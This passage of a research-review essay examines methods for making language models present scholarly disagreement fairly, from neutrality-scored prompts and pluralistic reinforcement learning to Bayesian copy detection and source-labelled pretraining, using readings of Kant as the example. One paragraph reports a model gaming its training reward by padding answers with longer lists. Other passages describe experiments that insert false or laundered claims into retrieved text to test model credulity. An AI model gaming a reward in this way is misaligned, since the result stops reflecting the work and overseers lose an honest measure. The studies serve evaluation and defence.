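> Specialists disagree about this. I find the one-world reading somewhat stronger, because it makes better sense of the 1787 preface, where Kant writes of considering the same objects from two sides. It is harder to reconcile with the 1781 passages where he calls bodies representations. If you think those passages show his real view, the two-world reading is the better choice.

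Before allowing a model to say which reading it prefers, a developer could check that the preference is stable. The developer could ask the question many times, reverse the order of the readings, and vary which reading the user claims to support. If the preference depends on the order or on the user's view, the model should report only how specialists are divided.

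## Prompting and training for balanced answers

Most students who ask about Kant will not ask how specialists disagree about him, so a developer who wants them to learn about the disagreement has to change the system. Researchers have tried changing the prompt, the rewards used in training, the way a system counts its sources, and the labels on its training text. Each approach copies only part of what historians do.

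### Telling a model to keep the disagreement

*The Rashomon Wikipedia* (Creanga, Dinu and Dinu, 2026) first compared the sources cited in the Romanian, Hungarian and English Wikipedia articles on the Battle of Posada, fought in 1330 between Hungary and Wallachia, a principality in what is now Romania. Only 2 of the 119 citations appeared in more than one edition. Language explains part of this, since Romanian editors naturally cite historians who write in Romanian. The paper did not examine uncontested topics, so it is unclear how unusual such a small overlap is.

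Creanga and colleagues then had Gemini 3.0 Pro classify which side each citation supported. It labelled 91.1 per cent of the Romanian article's citations pro-Romanian and 2.2 per cent pro-Hungarian. The figures for the Hungarian article were 23.1 and 25.0 per cent, and for the English one 31.8 per cent and zero. Two people who checked many of the labels mostly agreed with them, though the researchers warn that the checkers may have shared the national biases they were looking for. If the labels are right, the Romanian article presents a false consensus, even if its citations are real and its tone is neutral. Wikipedia's due weight rule does little to prevent this when editors judge a view's prominence by the literature in their own language.

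The researchers tested prompts on another event, the Night Attack of 1462, when Vlad the Impaler of Wallachia raided the camp of the Ottoman sultan Mehmed II. They extracted claims from the Romanian and Turkish articles, and a model paired the conflicting ones. For example, it paired the claim that the attack was a victory with the claim that it was a failed assassination. A model then wrote summaries under four different instructions, and a separate model instance scored each summary's neutrality from 0 to 1.

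Simply asking the model to summarize the sources scored 0.47, because it often adopted one side's version. Asking for a diplomatic report acceptable to both sides scored 0.95, and asking the model to write as a peer-reviewed historian scored 0.97. Telling it to preserve the conflict, attribute each claim to its source and leave the dispute unresolved scored highest, at 1.00.

That perfect score is weak evidence. Creanga and colleagues define a neutral summary as one that shows the conflict and attributes each side's claims without endorsing either. The winning prompt contains the same requirements, so the score largely measures whether the model followed its instructions. The judge was also a model, and the test covered a single event, so the lead of 0.03 over the historian's prompt means little. The poor result for the plain request is more informative, since most people type plain requests.

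The winning prompt has the model attribute claims to their sources, as historians do. It also avoids taking the midpoint between conflicting accounts, which Langlois and Seignobos warned against. If one source gives 15,000 Ottoman casualties and another gives 1,500, the summary reports both figures instead of averaging them. A historian would then ask how each author could have known the number and whom it made look good, but the prompt instructs the model to stop before these questions.

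The same prompt would probably produce a fair account of the one-world and two-world readings of Kant. But if a source claimed that Kant thought tables were illusions, the model would give that claim equal standing. Creanga and colleagues recognise the risk of false balance and want future systems to check facts as well.

### Rewarding a model for covering more views

An instruction to present several views only helps when someone includes it in the prompt. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* describes how to train a model to present them without being asked.

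The researchers started with about 31,000 social situations from a collection called ValuePrism, each with several views written by a language model and reviewed by people. They removed redundant views and had a model write new ones for situations with only three or four left. The resulting reference set had 30,781 situations with at least five views each.

They also trained a small program to measure how close two sentences are in meaning, so that they could quickly tell whether an answer contained a given view. It pairs each view in an answer with at most one reference view, and vice versa, so that a single vague sentence can't get credit for covering three views. On a test with paraphrased views, the program got every pairing right in 94.4 per cent of cases.

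The language model first imitated 16,000 example answers, each of which listed several views and then summarized them in prose. It then practised by reinforcement learning on 12,000 situations. It wrote several answers to each one, and training made it more likely to produce answers like those that scored above the group's average. The score had three parts:

reward = coverage (up to 1.5) + distinctness (up to 0.3) + format (up to 0.2)

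The coverage score rises in steps with the share of reference views that the answer matches, and the distinctness score with the share of the answer's views that do not repeat each other. Suppose a question has five reference views, and an answer lists five distinct views, three of which match. The answer earns 1.2 for coverage, 0.3 for distinctness and, if correctly formatted, 0.2 for format, for a total of 1.7 out of 2.

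The researchers compared the trained models with models explicitly instructed to give several views. One of these, Modular Pluralism, combines the outputs of several models that represent different communities.

| System | Match with the reference views (0 to 100) | Coverage of opinions that people wrote (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, with instructions | 27.3 | 0.337 |
| Qwen3-8B after training, without instructions | 47.2 | 0.428 |
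| GPT-OSS-20B, with instructions | 34.0 | 0.421 |
| Modular Pluralism | 39.2 | 0.389 |
| GPT-5.4, with instructions | 39.2 | 0.441 |

Training clearly improved Qwen3-8B on both measures. The trained model scored higher than the much larger GPT-5.4 on the first measure and slightly lower on the second. The first measure used situations from the same collection as the training data, so some of the trained model's lead probably came from learning what kinds of views that collection contains. The second used Poole-Dayan and colleagues' questions and their participants' opinions, but Gemini 2.5 Flash judged whether the answers covered those opinions, and a larger Gemini model had been a poor substitute for the participants.

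When the researchers removed the distinctness part of the reward, a model could game it by writing a longer list, which has more chances to match a reference view. The answers kept getting longer after about 20 training steps. Their length stabilized when the researchers restored that part.

The formula also does not penalise views outside the reference set, even when they are distinct, so the reward measures coverage but not validity. If specialists supplied five readings of Kant, an answer could list four of them, add the false claim that he thought tables were illusions, and still earn the full 2 points, because the coverage reward reaches its maximum at 80 per cent. Since the reward depends almost entirely on the list of views, a model could also follow a fair list with a slanted summary, which is the part most users would read. The researchers did find that the summaries covered more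 of the reference views as training went on.

Like a historian's survey, this training covers a range of positions, but it omits who holds each one, how many others agree and what the evidence is. Adapting it to intellectual history would also require many reference sets. The researchers trained on 12,000 situations, while only three questions in the PhilPapers survey asked what a past philosopher thought. A developer would be tempted to let a model write the missing sets, and the reward would then include any framing that model had absorbed.

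### Counting copies once

Textual editors infer copying from shared errors. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2009) turned this method into a program in *Integrating Conflicting Data*. Their example has five sources that list where five computer scientists work. Only source A is right about everyone. D and E copied C, and E made one mistake in copying.

| Source | Stonebraker | Dewitt | Bernstein | Carey | Halevy |
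|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (all correct) | MIT | MSR | MSR | UCI | Google |
| B | Berkeley | MSR | MSR | AT&T | Google |
| C | MIT | UWisc | MSR | BEA | UW |
| D (copied C) | MIT | UWisc | MSR | BEA | UW |
| E (copied C) | MS | UWisc | MSR | BEA | UW |

A majority vote gives the wrong employer for Dewitt, Carey and Halevy. A and B agree on three people, but they are right each time, as two careful sources would be. C and D agree on three wrong answers, which two independent sources would seldom do because there are many wrong employers to choose from.

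The program uses Bayes' theorem to measure this difference. For a test on real data, Dong and colleagues assumed that a fifth of independent entries are wrong, that each question has 100 possible wrong answers, and that copiers copy 80 per cent of their entries. On those assumptions, a shared correct entry multiplies the odds of copying by 1.2, a shared wrong entry multiplies them by about 400, and a disagreement divides them by 5. If the odds start at 1 to 4, they fall to about 1 to 58 for A and B and rise above 20 million to 1 for C and D.

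The program then discounts the copied votes. Given that D and E each copied C, it counts each of them as a fifth of a vote, the chance that the source found the entry independently. UWisc then gets 1.4 votes for Dewitt, and MSR gets 2. The same discount corrects Halevy's employer but not Carey's, because A and B disagree about Carey. To get Carey right, the program also has to give more weight to A, the most accurate source. In practice, the program isn't told which entries are true, so it starts with provisional answers, uses them to estimate which sources copied which, recounts the votes, and repeats until the answers stop changing.

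Dong and colleagues tested the method on the author lists that 877 online bookshops gave for computer science books. They checked the results for 100 books against the covers. A majority vote among the shops was right for 71 per cent of these books. Discounting copied lists raised this to 83 per cent, and also weighting shops by accuracy and allowing for similar spellings raised it to 89 per cent. The most-copied shops were not especially reliable, since a vote among the top ten alone was right only 58 per cent of the time.

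In a simulation, weighting sources by accuracy while ignoring copying did worse than a simple vote, because sources that repeat the same error make each other look accurate. *LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) points out that a 2025 retrieval system could overcount copies in this way, since it estimates sources' reliability from how much they agree.

Schuster and colleagues' fine-tuning made a model less sensitive to repetition, but a system can also remove copies before they reach the model. Metales and colleagues tried this by inserting claims into 15,084 real news articles and giving the model one report from each group of suspected copies. The share of false claims that phi4 accepted fell from between 57 and 67 per cent to 9 per cent for plain copies, 14 per cent for reworded copies, and 34 per cent for reworded copies with invented details. The filter also reduced the share of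 true claims accepted, by 2.4 percentage points for phi4 and 10 for Llama 3.2.

Counting the groups without a model to judge the claims worked badly. A detector that catches 92 per cent of copies has a 57 per cent chance of missing at least one out of ten, and each missed copy is counted as an independent source.

Jiao and colleagues tested whether models take copying into account when they can see who cited whom. They wrote pairs of page sets about invented claims, all in the same neutral style. The two sets in each pair differed only in two citations, which determined whether the pages traced back to a single origin or to two independent ones. The table shows how often six of the 12 models presented the claim as established.

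| Model | One origin, out of 100 | Two origins, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 93 |
| o3 | 12 | 71 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53 | 62 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98 | 98 |

Only the first three changed their answers much when the citations changed. Some of the others could identify a weak origin but did not use this information. When the researchers asked GPT-4o directly, it flagged 97 of 100 claims whose origin was weak or circular. When it had to answer from its own written summary of the pages, it presented the claim as established in 76 of 100 answers. Attaching its earlier verdict to the summary reduced this number to 3.

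A research system could therefore trace a claim's origin once and pass the verdict along with the text. But it could pass along a wrong verdict just as easily. When a weaker model supplied the verdicts and wrongly labelled a claim as independently supported, the answers presented the claim as established in 159 of 164 cases.

These methods are harder to use on commentaries about Kant. Jiao and colleagues supplied the citations, but a study guide may not name the encyclopedia its author relied on. Partial copying is also hard to detect. In one of Dong and colleagues' simulations, a thousand sources that copied every entry could not overturn one true entry, but six sources that copied only half of their entries could.

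Shared factual errors are better evidence of copying than a shared reading of the *Critique*, because nobody has shown that the one-world or two-world reading is false. If two study guides misquote the 1787 preface in the same odd way, they probably have a common source, and an editor can conclude this without deciding what Kant meant.

### Labelling the training text

A model might learn which sources to trust if its training text were labelled by source. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) tested this on a small scale in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. They replaced the names of famous people with random aliases and trained a model on questions and answers about them. The training text also included statements of who each alias was, each starting with one of two random strings that acted as the name of a source. One string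 always marked true statements, and the other always marked false ones.

The researchers then trained the model on statements about new aliases, with no questions and answers to check them against. The model later answered questions about these people better when the reliable string had introduced them. The effect was small, but it appeared across 20 runs and was larger in larger models. When the researchers asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better with a third string, which it had never seen before, than with the reliable one, and this result is still unexplained.

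The model had in effect learned to weigh a source by its record, as historians do. But here that record is how well the source agrees with the rest of the training text. The *Apocryphon of John* contradicts much of what earlier writers repeated about the Gnostics, so this kind of training could teach a model to discount it.

Researchers have also tried labeling documents in pretraining. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes putting each document's web address before its text. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) reports that a model trained this way on 60 billion tokens did as well on standard tests as an ordinary model trained on 100 billion.

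This may be sorting by site rather than source criticism. The first of these papers offers two explanations. The model may learn which sites are useful, or it may group what it reads by site without learning anything about quality. In the paper's experiments, topic labels generated by a model worked about as well as site addresses, which fits the second explanation better.

Later findings are mixed. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* reports no training speed-up from topic labels or quality scores. *Beyond URLs* (2025) reports that fine-grained quality scores do help, although the model did not seem to use them consistently. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that labels can make a model worse at inferring the kind of text from a short passage. These results concern training speed and general performance, so they don't show whether a model trained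 with labels weighs conflicting sources better.

*DebugLM* (2026) trains a model to tag each answer with the name of the dataset it came from. With Llama-3-8B, the tags were right 95.9 per cent of the time on average, compared with 98.0 per cent for a separate classifier. A tag can identify only a collection of documents, so a student who wants to check a claim about Kant would still need an author and a page.

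Dates would be a natural label for historical text and would address Inference Magazine's complaint that pretraining leaves out when a text was written. A model could then link one sense of "rights" with 1689 and another with 1949. The dates would have to be those of the original works, not later editions.

### Motives, silences and intentions

Attribution, dating and discounting copies are the easiest of the historian's practices to transfer to language models, because someone can check whether a claim is in the named source, when a book was first published, and whether two texts share an error. Judging a witness's motives, interpreting what a source leaves out and recovering an author's intention have no tested counterpart that can be checked this way, though some experiments come close.

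Historians ask what a witness had to gain. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (Wu and Shi, 2026) compared how models and people judge a whistleblower's motives. The models rated duty and concern for others higher than people did, and self-interest and intent to harm lower. The researchers also estimated these ratings from the models' internal states. The estimates matched the stated ratings for the two bad motives but were lower than the stated ratings for the two good ones, so some of the overrating of good motives appeared only when the models gave their answers.

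People can misjudge a whistleblower too, so the gap does not prove that the models were wrong. But it is a reason to test whether a model would trust Xenophon too much when he defends Socrates. *Beyond Skepticism* (2026), about teaching, and *Under the Influence* (2026), about AI agents, cover the related skill of adjusting how far to believe speakers based on their incentives. Historical witnesses are harder to judge because the historian often has to work out their incentives from the same biased accounts.

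Models have trouble noticing what a text leaves out, even in simple cases. *AbsenceBench* (2025) tests whether models can identify what was removed from a document when they are given both the original and the shortened copy. Models did poorly, and did worse when less was missing. They improved substantially when a placeholder marked each gap, perhaps because a model's attention mechanism works on the tokens in a text and an unmarked gap has no token.

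*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes the same weakness in models that check AI-written medical notes. A panel that reviewed the suspected errors confirmed 32.2 per cent of the wrong doses but only 6.1 per cent of the omissions. An automated search for a better prompt produced one that made the judge work through a list of items. This resembles Langlois and Seignobos's rule that an author's silence counts as evidence when the author set out to list every case.

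A checklist would work well for finding what a model's summary of the Kant dispute leaves out, because specialists could list the readings it should include. It is less useful for finding what a historical source leaves out, because the historian first has to work out what the author would have mentioned. For example, Marbot's silence about crossing the Danube is suspicious only because he was applying for promotion at the time.

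The Rashomon method for summarizing conflicts pairs claims that contradict each other, so it would also miss claims that only one side makes. For example, Creanga and colleagues found that Russian Wikipedia's coverage of Bessarabia barely mentioned Soviet deportations for almost two decades, while the Romanian coverage stressed them.

Researchers have proposed ways to recover an author's intention but have run no comparable experiments. Razeghi wants systems to declare the assumptions behind a reading, set labelled rival readings side by side, and show the passages that support each one. Razeghi also suggests criteria for judging the result, including whether the reading of each part fits the whole text. These steps would help a student check a reading of Kant. But Razeghi leaves the interpreting to people, and the passages alone do not show what an author was doing in writing them.

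To test whether a model can recover an intention, researchers would need texts whose authors' intentions are known from other evidence, such as a private letter confirming that a pamphlet was ironic. The model would work from the pamphlet and other writing of the time, without having seen the letter. This test could work for a question as simple as whether the author was serious. Transcendental idealism could not be tested this way, because specialists still disagree about what Kant meant even though he explained himself in a letter of 1792.
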